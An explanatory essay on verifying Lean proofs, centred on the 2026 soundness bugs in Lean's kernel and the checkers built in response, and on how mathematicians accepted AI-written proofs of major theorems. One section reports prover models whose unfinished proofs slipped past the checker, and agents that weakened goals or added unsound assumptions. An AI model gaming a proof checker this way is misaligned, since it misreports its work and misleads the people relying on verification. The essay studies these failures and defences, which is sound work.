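Cedar suits formal proof unusually well. Its decision to allow or deny a request depends only on the policies, the data and the request itself, so the formal model doesn't have to describe a network, a clock or several programs running at once. Each of its most important rules fits on one line. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the language's designers kept it simple enough for automatic analysis from the start. A mistake in Cedar could expose private data in every application that uses Cedar, which justifies the effort of proof.

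Cedar is less stable than one might expect, judging by how often its test generator needed changes. But the basic rules for combining policies stay the same as the rest of the language grows, and that may be enough stability.

Nobody seems to have measured how much ordinary software shares these traits. Kleppmann reports that formal methods are uncommon in industry even for medical devices and aircraft, though he blames the difficulty of writing proofs, which AI is reducing. Ganguly and colleagues found that 87% of 2,356 programming puzzles could go through their whole pipeline from Rust to Lean. But these were small, self-contained problems, and an agent wrote the Rust so that it would translate into Lean.

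Amazon's engineers relied heavily on fuzzing for a feature that splits large databases across machines, as they describe in ACM Queue. Even Cedar has no Lean model of its parser, which made up about a quarter of the Rust product in 2024. The team had no suitable Lean library for building one and wasn't sure what it would prove about the parser.

A program that is unsuitable for formal proof as a whole can still contain a part that is suitable. Applications that adopted Cedar had mixed their access rules with the rest of their code, and now send access decisions to a separate engine with a clear specification. Developers could do the same with other calculations that depend only on their inputs, such as working out a tax or checking a digital signature. They would still have to review the code connecting these components to the rest of the program, the kind of code that contained all three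 of the 2026 vulnerabilities.

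## Faults in Lean's own checker in 2026

Mistral's argument depends on Lean being a "perfect verifier", because people can skip reading an AI-written proof only if the kernel rejects every invalid one. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a Lean checker, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. But in 2026, people began using AI to search proof assistants for such bugs, and they found several in Lean 4.

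A single soundness bug can be enough to prove anything. In Lean, `False` is a statement that has no proof, and every other statement follows from it:

```lean
theorem anything (p : Prop) (h : False) : p := h.elim
```

Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can therefore "prove" any theorem, and its negation too.

### From Rocq to the Collatz conjecture

In March, Claude helped find seven soundness bugs in Rocq, whose logic closely resembles Lean's. On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug in Lean's kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug was fairly harmless because, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker had to run a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

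Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it.

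The proof was invalid. It relied on a fault in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is one that an author defines by listing the ways to build its values, and a nested one uses itself inside another type. For example, each node of this tree holds a list of smaller trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : Nat → List Tree → Tree
```

The kernel translates such definitions into a simpler form, and it failed to check one component that the translation dropped. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source files, did check that component. The fault could therefore be triggered only through metaprogramming, meaning code that constructs definitions and sends them straight to the kernel.

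Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier attacked lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the team proposed a fix one hour later. New releases followed the same day, three days after the disproof became public.

nanoda had accepted the disproof for a different reason. It did check the component that Lean's kernel missed, but the copy Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had since fixed. The disproof combined the two faults. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models had become good enough to find them.

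### The August bug hunt

After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August he had found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. He then reported three more serious faults, each of which led to a proof of `False`. Lean's developers released fixes for them on 21 August, and de Moura published a second postmortem three days later.

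The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes how the independent checkers fared against each of the three. With the Collatz bug, the results for nanoda were:

| Fault in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Missing check on nested types (July) | Yes, in a version that was a week old |
| Saved results of earlier comparisons could change the answers to later ones | No |
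| Incomplete test of whether an expression is a statement | **Yes** |
| A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | No |

Another independent checker, lean4lean, had the July bug because its author, Mario Carneiro, had copied that part of the official design. Lean's developers believe lean4lean didn't have the August fault, which nanoda also had.

A second checker is therefore useful, but it gives less protection than multiplying the two error rates would imply. If each checker wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. That estimate might be reasonable for honest mistakes, but an attacker can look for one proof that gets past both checkers, as the Collatz disproof did.

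The developers also hardened code that nobody had shown could be used to prove `False`. The kernel now rechecks some rules it generates and refuses to compute enormous numbers. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions could return wrong results in rare cases. GMP is part of the trusted base, even though a count of the kernel's own lines doesn't include it.

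All three August faults needed deliberately constructed input. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who only write their own. The "perfect verifier" remained fairly reliable over the summer for authors trying to write valid proofs in the ordinary way. But Mistral wants people to accept AI agents' proofs without reading them, and Lean's manual classifies such proofs as untrusted.

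### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a fake Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fit in a screenshot, which showed that the editor had marked it as accepted. Anthropic's real proof took 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fake proof relied on native evaluation, in which Lean runs a calculation as compiled code.

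The fault was in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For certain inputs, the compiled version returned a different answer from the function's logical definition. A proof could combine the two answers into a contradiction and derive any statement from it.

The false result entered the proof as an axiom, not through a fault in the kernel. `#print axioms` listed that axiom next to the standard three, but a reader would still need to know that its name means "trust the compiler".

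Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for an associated memory problem about three hours after the report, but took five days to make the two versions of the function agree. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (June 2026) notes that similar bugs, in compiled code and in hand-written substitutes for Lean functions, had already produced proofs of `False`. People who need a strong guarantee can refuse proofs that use native evaluation, but some large calculations then become too slow to check.

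### What each defence removes

Lean's developers recommend a series of checks, each of which deals with problems that the previous ones miss:

| Check | What it removes | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the axioms | Unfinished proofs, invented axioms, native evaluation | An honest author and a sound kernel |
| Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that an author registered without the kernel checking them | Well-formed files and an honest statement |
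| Comparator | Altered statements, and hostile code that runs during the build | The trusted statement, the sandbox and the checkers |
| Independent checkers | Faults in a single checker | No false proof getting past all of them |
| A verified kernel | Programming mistakes in the checker | The compiler, the runtime and a set theory |

Once a person has written the trusted statement, Comparator works as follows, according to the Lean Language Reference:

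1. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the submission's code away from the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the finished proof term as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the theorem matches the trusted statement, then replays the proof through Lean's kernel, an external checker or both.

Hulin's bug didn't affect Comparator because only data leave the sandbox, so hostile code never runs beside the kernel that makes the final decision. The Collatz bug did affect it, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges, because the exported data could themselves make the kernel accept a false proof. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the data, and Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default. Comparator could also have faults of its own. Its README, leanprover's *Comparator* (2025), cautioned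 that nobody had yet independently tested the tool's resistance to malicious input.

Rechecking became easier in October, when Lean 4.35.0 introduced the command `lake check`. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the command exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox, using the official kernel without the rest of Lean. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other checkers and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which might cause the ordinary version to return a wrong answer.

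### A proof about the checker

Two of the four additional checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own proofs. Breitner began the work that led to them on 30 July, two days after the Collatz report. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls asking Claude for a modified nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic of sets. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical, and he gave it up.

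con-leche avoids that cost because its proof covers the program once and for all, so the program doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. Claude wrote the checker and the proof, both in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision. On the whole of Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type corresponds to a set, and each value of the type corresponds to a member of that set. A statement is a type and its proofs are values of that type, so each proof corresponds to a member of the statement's set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

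This argument assumes that the set theory is consistent. con-leche follows Carneiro's model of Lean's logic, which uses the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) and adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Most mathematicians would be very surprised if this theory turned out to be contradictory. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

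Relying on con-leche's proof is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked it. A soundness bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through, but only if the mistake triggered the bug. Other checkers can recheck the proof.

The larger gap is between the program in the theorem and the program that runs. con-leche is written in Lean, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make it run incorrectly. Examples of such faults are August's counter overflow and the earlier overflow exposed by Gopinathan's attack on lean-zip. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, then used Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof would be very unlikely to pass both checkers. People who rely on con-ron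 still have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

The verification of lean4lean isn't finished, but in October de Moura expected it to take only a few more months. He says an attempt to verify its handling of inductive types would have exposed the Collatz bug, which is a good reason to do this kind of work before an attacker finds such a bug. Verification also has to continue after the first proof, because Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel and Breitner has to update con-leche and its proof to match.

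Lean projects are also becoming too large for the present method, which exports everything and checks it again from the start. De Moura reports that one project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. Still, con-leche was ready by November, when mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether the kernel should be so large

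Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s and is closely associated with Isabelle, thinks Lean's troubles come from its design. He makes two connected objections in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published two days after the Collatz fix.

Lean keeps the complete proof term, which can take a great deal of memory, partly so that independent checkers can read it. In the 1970s, Robin Milner devised a way to do without stored proofs. A proof assistant can have a type called "theorem", and the programming language can prevent any code outside the kernel from creating values of that type. The kernel offers only the rules of logic as operations, so every theorem must have come from valid steps, and nothing needs to record them. Isabelle descends from this approach. Paulson compares keeping proofs for independent checkers to towing a spare car everywhere,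 only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

The other objection is that too much is built into Lean's kernel, including inductive types and their rules, where the Collatz bug was. Paulson also traces several of Rocq's soundness bugs to recursive functions and pattern matching in its kernel. Isabelle's kernel has a much smaller logic, and its developers construct inductive types and recursive functions from that logic outside the kernel. The construction is laborious, but a mistake in it can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison between theft and honest toil to contrast postulating these features, as Lean does, with constructing them.

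De Moura defends stored proofs in his postmortem, though he doesn't answer Paulson directly. Some people had suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could send the kernel a malformed definition. De Moura calls this misguided, since an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files by hand or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to run in its own process and reject bad input wherever it came from. Stored proof terms make this possible because one program can produce a proof and a separate one can check it.

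Evidence against Paulson's claim about independent checkers came two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the additional mistakes Selsam had found by then. Nanoda later rejected both exploits of the faulty comparisons. Paulson could reply that people found these bugs by searching for them, and that nanoda hadn't flagged a false theorem in real use. But the lack of such cases is also what one would expect if few people had ever attacked the kernel.

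Paulson mainly wants a kernel with few mistakes. He has a strong case that a smaller logic helps, though he acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs. If soundness were the main concern, he would choose the smaller systems HOL Light or HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. De Moura mainly wants to accept proofs from people and programs that may be hostile. Being able to recheck the same proof on another machine with another program is a considerable advantage for that purpose. It also lets users recheck old proofs whenever somebody fixes a kernel bug.

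Lean has since moved some way towards Paulson's position while keeping proof terms. Breitner's work on his abandoned checker also produced a tool that constructs any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the expected rules hold, which is very close to what Paulson means by honest toil. The tool caught both exploits of the faulty comparisons. Arthur Adjedj, another Lean developer, is working on simpler kernels.

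### Do models cheat the checker unprompted?

The false proofs of August came from people who were looking for bugs. It would be more worrying if an agent with an ordinary task, such as proving a lemma, looked for a kernel bug because the proof was too hard. Breitner wrote in December that he had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. This is one person's experience, but few people are better placed to hear of such a case.

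A less serious fault had already made some unfinished proofs appear complete in 2025. The proofs, by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, used a command that suggests possible next steps. Lean should have warned that they were unfinished, but a bug in its front end suppressed the warning, and Lean never recorded the theorem. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum (Kudryashov and Rute, 2025), Yury Kudryashov assumed that a normal build would have caught this. Jason Rute replied that the proof passed the editor, the build and even lean4checker, which replays recorded theorems and so did not check this one.

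The kernel never received the theorem, so it hadn't accepted anything false. Comparing the result with the intended statement would have shown that the theorem was missing. In another thread that month, Rute (2025) proposed a checker that would trace a proof's axioms and compare its statement with a reference. Work on Comparator, which does both, began in June 2025.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek's model cheated deliberately, and Rute thought it might have treated the step as legitimate reasoning. Training can produce the behavior either way, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever gets past the checker, including the use of a flaw. In the forum thread *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) warned of an arms race in which developers would not even learn that a model had found a flaw. The proposed remedy was to include some false theorems in the training set, since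 a "proof" of one would show that the checker was faulty. But developers who kept discarding the models they caught might end up with one that avoided proving the false theorems.

Having another model read the proofs is less reliable. GasStationManager gave the DeepSeek proof with the unfinished step to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean, and both noticed it. They also rejected a different DeepSeek proof that the proof checkers had accepted, because they couldn't follow its tactics.

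Unusual proofs aren't always cheating. GasStationManager found that another model, Kimina-Prover, had used native evaluation in 11 of its solutions to competition problems in the miniF2F benchmark. In the one example described, the model sensibly used it to count the members of a small set. A later audit suggests that the DeepSeek trick was not universal. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) listed the axioms of every successful proof by three models and found that none of the proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2 or Kimina-Prover depended on `sorry`. The audit used Lean 4.15.0, which predates the fix for the front-end bug.

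Agents do use simpler tricks unprompted. Microsoft's researchers saw models working on SymCrypt weaken goals or add unsound assumptions. These tricks don't require a soundness bug in the kernel and are much easier to find than one. Fixing the statement and allowing only a short list of axioms stops most of them, and SafeVerify protected Leanstral's training in the same way. Agents have not exploited the kernel unprompted so far, but this is weaker reassurance about future models, because by the summer of 2026 models could find such bugs when asked.

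### Checker faults and wrong statements

For most users, a wrong or misleading statement is a much larger risk than a fault in the kernel. The false proofs of 2026 needed carefully constructed input, while people and models often write wrong specifications by accident. Half of CLEVER's reference specifications were arguably wrong, and so were about 8% of VERINA's. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its AI-written papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), estimates that the code for about 38 of these, or 13%, doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well have assumed so.

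Additional checkers do nothing about this. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates it with the Goldbach conjecture, according to which every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. He deliberately misstated it using Lean's subtraction on natural numbers, which never goes below zero. In simplified form, his version asks for primes `p` and `q` with

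```lean
(p + q) - n = 0
```

when it should ask for `p + q = n`. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even `n` from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernels on Comparator's website accepted the proof, and all six were right to, because the statement is true. It just isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Of the 999,998 even numbers he checked, 3 and 3 really do add up to only one.

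Fixing a bug in Lean's kernel protects everyone who updates Lean and rechecks their proofs, but correcting a specification helps only the people who use it. Someone still has to read each new specification carefully.

An attacker can do more damage with a kernel bug than with a wrong specification. Anyone can read a specification, and trying a few values may reveal that it's wrong. A kernel bug lets an attacker submit a false proof of a correctly written statement, so reading the statement carefully won't reveal the problem. Someone who pays for proofs from strangers, or runs unreviewed AI-written code because it came with a proof, should therefore read the specification and also recheck the proof with current versions of several checkers.

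## Mathematics accepted on the strength of a Lean proof

Mistral names research mathematics before critical software as a field that human review holds back. Mathematics ought to be the easier of the two, because nobody has to run a theorem. If the statement is right and the proof is valid, the job is finished. In the autumn of 2026, AI models produced four results that tested this:

- On 4 September, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.
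- In early October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code.
- On 26 October, the company Axiom published a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in 43.1 million lines.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no written version.

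Reading the Riemann proof alone would take over six months at one line per second, day and night. People read the statements instead, and how much they had to read varied enormously among the four results.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads the human-run Fermat project from which Mistral built FLTEval. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, he published a guide on his blog, Xena, to what "checked in Lean" means when an AI wrote the code. He asks four questions:

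1. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the statement in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs somebody who knows the mathematics. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. With a shorter name, his Lean version reads:

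```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this definition, and it looks right. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and its negation has a one-line proof:

```lean
theorem not_fermat : ¬ Fermat := fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Requiring `a`, `b` and `c` to be positive repairs the statement.

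This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement and the failed attempts would soon lead someone to the cause. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Suppose the author had required only that, for any positive `a`, `b` and `c`, some exponent `n ≥ 3` makes `aⁿ + bⁿ` differ from `cⁿ`. That is true and takes a few lines to prove. If `c` is larger than both `a` and `b`, `cⁿ` eventually exceeds the sum, and otherwise it is always smaller. The proof would compile without exploiting a bug, and it would prove the statement as written.

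Even compiling a proof can be difficult. When Anthropic sent Buzzard its Fermat proof, he ran it in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile on that machine as Mathlib does. Comparator then confirmed the result.

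Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind that website's own pages, which instances of an AI model write. The question about kernels exposed no mistakes, since six kernels accepted all 26 files, although two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The question about meaning exposed 13 sentences on the site that claimed more than the files proved. AI agents compared the sentences with the files, so they may have missed others.

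### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof in a day

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, its value is the sum of 1/1ˢ, 1/2ˢ, 1/3ˢ and so on, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all these other points have real part 1/2, which puts a tight limit on how irregularly prime numbers occur. In slightly simplified notation, Mathlib states the hypothesis like this:

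```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. `n` can again be 0, but the list correctly starts at −2 because −2 × (0 + 1) is −2. The condition `s ≠ 1` is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return a value for every input.

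The remaining name to check is `riemannZeta`, because the hypothesis would be trivially true if it stood for a function that is never zero. Mathlib rules this out with proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the sum above whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed this part of Mathlib and used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem, the result that sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... contain infinitely many primes. Their paper appeared more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so they had no reason to choose a definition that would make his theorem easier.

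The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered each of Buzzard's questions in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and all had obtained the same exported proof. Two programs had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched a short file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers had accepted the exported proof. One of the checkers was con-leche, which Breitner had only just finished proving correct. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

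Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, separately checked the proof. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. Alpöge's code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Rubinstein explains why each of the five main theorems means what it should. Readers can learn what Alpöge proved from these five statements and the definitions they use.

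On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Its five statements are identical to Alpöge's, so nobody had to reread them to know what the new version proved. By the next day, six kernels had accepted it.

On the same day that Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months and that Vakil had planned to wait another year before making it public. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The problems may be repairable, but months of expert reading had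 not established whether the proof was correct, whereas computers checked Alpöge's 17 million lines in a day.

### A simple theorem with 5,600 lines of definitions

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which don't break down any further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. As Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) explains, the list consists of these groups:

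- the cyclic groups of prime order;
- the alternating groups on at least five symbols;
- sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type;
- 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Scientific American (2015) described the theorem as quite simple, and an English sentence can state it. But Lean needs a definition of every group the sentence mentions. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote a formal statement by hand without attempting the proof. The statement is a few lines long, but each line names groups that he first had to define. He defined most of the sporadic groups by giving a few generating elements and the equations they satisfy, so a single misprint could produce a completely different group.

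Axiom's statement relies on Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of it. Buzzard considers about 5,600 lines crucial because they contain the relevant definitions. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom managed to prove it.

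This evidence is stronger than it may sound, but it rules out only mistakes that leave a group off the list. If a misprint had turned the Monster into some other group, the real Monster would have been missing and the theorem would have been false, so Axiom's agents couldn't have proved it without a bug in the kernel. A definition that includes too many groups makes the theorem easier to prove, so the proof doesn't rule out that mistake. If every simple group satisfied the definition of "Lie type", for example, the theorem would be trivial. A reader with limited time is therefore better off looking for definitions that are too loose, which is a much smaller job than checking every equation for every sporadic group.

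A second set of definitions would also help. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups from codes, lattices and geometries, and proves how many elements each group has and that each is simple. If somebody proved that Tau Ceti's versions match these, a mistake could survive only if both sources shared it, as with the two definitions of "sorted" in Princeton's chapter. The other 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster, would need some other check.

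Axiom's work revealed problems in the written proof. Most were typographical errors, errors in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom called 34 of the problems noteworthy. The most substantial was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found the problem and proved the theorem another way. Mathematicians had been right to believe the classification, even though some of the published arguments for it didn't work as written.

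By contrast, mathematicians learned essentially nothing about the theorem from the Fermat proof, as Buzzard wrote when it appeared. He was already 99.9% sure that the written proof was right, and the Lean version follows it closely. But the Fermat statement is much easier to read than the classification, and nobody needs to know how the proof divides up the cases. Anthropic's main argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier Lean proof handles the smaller odd primes. A human referee would have to check that the two parts leave no gap, but Lean does this automatically, because a proof that missed an exponent wouldn't match a statement about all of them.

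### What Mathlib's reviewers had already read

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis took little reading in November because it uses definitions from Mathlib, and experts had already reviewed them, as they do every addition to the library. Later work tests the definitions further. A wrong definition of the zeta function would have made well-known facts about the function impossible to prove, and someone would have investigated.

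For other famous problems, this work hasn't been done yet. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry. The statement takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which doesn't yet define some of the basic concepts, including the cycle class map. If an AI proved the conjecture tomorrow, mathematicians would have to read those 10,000 lines to know what it had proved.

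This is one reason Buzzard has continued his own Fermat project, which has £1 million of public funding over five years. He promised his funders he would add fundamental objects from modern number theory to Mathlib, and Anthropic's proof doesn't do that. Once a definition passes review, anyone checking a later theorem that uses it has less to read.

Software seldom has this advantage, because most verified programs define their own concepts. Verifying a program is therefore more like verifying the classification than the Riemann hypothesis, and the people who accept the proof have to read the new definitions.

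### Papers whose Lean code proves something else

OpenAI's papers raised a different problem. Many of them came with both a written proof and Lean code, and the two don't always match. In roughly 38 of 290, the code leaves out the main theorem. One of these papers has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls even that an impressive achievement, though it isn't the full conjecture. His impression is that OpenAI released the papers while some of the formalizations were incomplete.

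The count of 38 doesn't mean that the other 252 papers are fine. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had yet gone through all four questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect them to fail. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because most of the papers had no Lean code.

Even when the statements match, the Lean proof may follow a different argument. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. Lean can then establish that the theorem is true even if the written argument is wrong. This doesn't matter to readers who only want the theorem, but those who want to learn the method from the paper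 may learn one that doesn't work. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof. He had versions that ran to more than 250,000 pages.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about OpenAI's release as a whole. They found that many of the formal and informal versions differ, sometimes subtly. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a prominent warning about such differences. Lean's kernel has checked the code, but people still need to verify that its statements match those in the papers.

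The four results compare as follows:

| Result | Lines of Lean | What a person must read to know what it proves | Was the theorem in doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | One line | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million, later 76,000 | A few lines, with definitions from Mathlib | Yes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | A few lines and about 5,600 lines of definitions | Hardly |
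| OpenAI's papers with Lean code | Varies | 290 statements, their definitions and the matching statements in the papers | Usually |

How much a person has to read depends on the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. One version of the Riemann proof is over 200 times as long as the other, but both have the same statements. OpenAI's collection takes the most reading, though none of its proofs is known for its length, because each paper has its own statement to compare.

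This supports Mistral's argument when the statement is short and uses definitions that people have already reviewed. When the definitions are long or new, a proof removes the need to check each step, but people still have a lot to read.

### An objection from 1979

In 1979, long before anyone could produce proofs like these, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that such proofs would convince nobody. They were attacking program verification, but they began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem.

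De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that publishing a proof is only the start. Mathematicians then explain it to colleagues, who look for mistakes, find simpler versions, and use the result in their own work. This process exposes most mistakes, and confidence grows as the theorem survives. But it depends on people finding the proof interesting enough to discuss. Formal proofs of programs, they said, are so long and tedious that nobody will read them, discuss them or use them in other work. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to a verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". They concluded that such proofs could never earn belief in the way mathematical proofs do.

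In November 2026, mathematicians did almost exactly what the three had thought unreasonable. They accepted a proof on the strength of programs' checks, although nobody had read it and it was 850 times as long as the imaginary one.

The acceptance still relied on a social process. People had reviewed Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and used it to prove other theorems. Others had spent the summer attacking Lean's kernel and fixing the flaws they found, and had written several independent checkers. Dozens of people then repeated the Riemann check on their own machines. People had applied the reading and reuse that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis valued to the definitions and the checkers, which every later proof can share. Buzzard is more cautious where this hasn't happened, as with the sporadic groups in Tau Ceti.

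The classification also shows the limits of the process they admired. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* examines the roles of trust and consensus in its history. Few people can have read all 15,000 pages of the proof. The consensus was right about the theorem, but finding every repair the published arguments needed took a formal proof.

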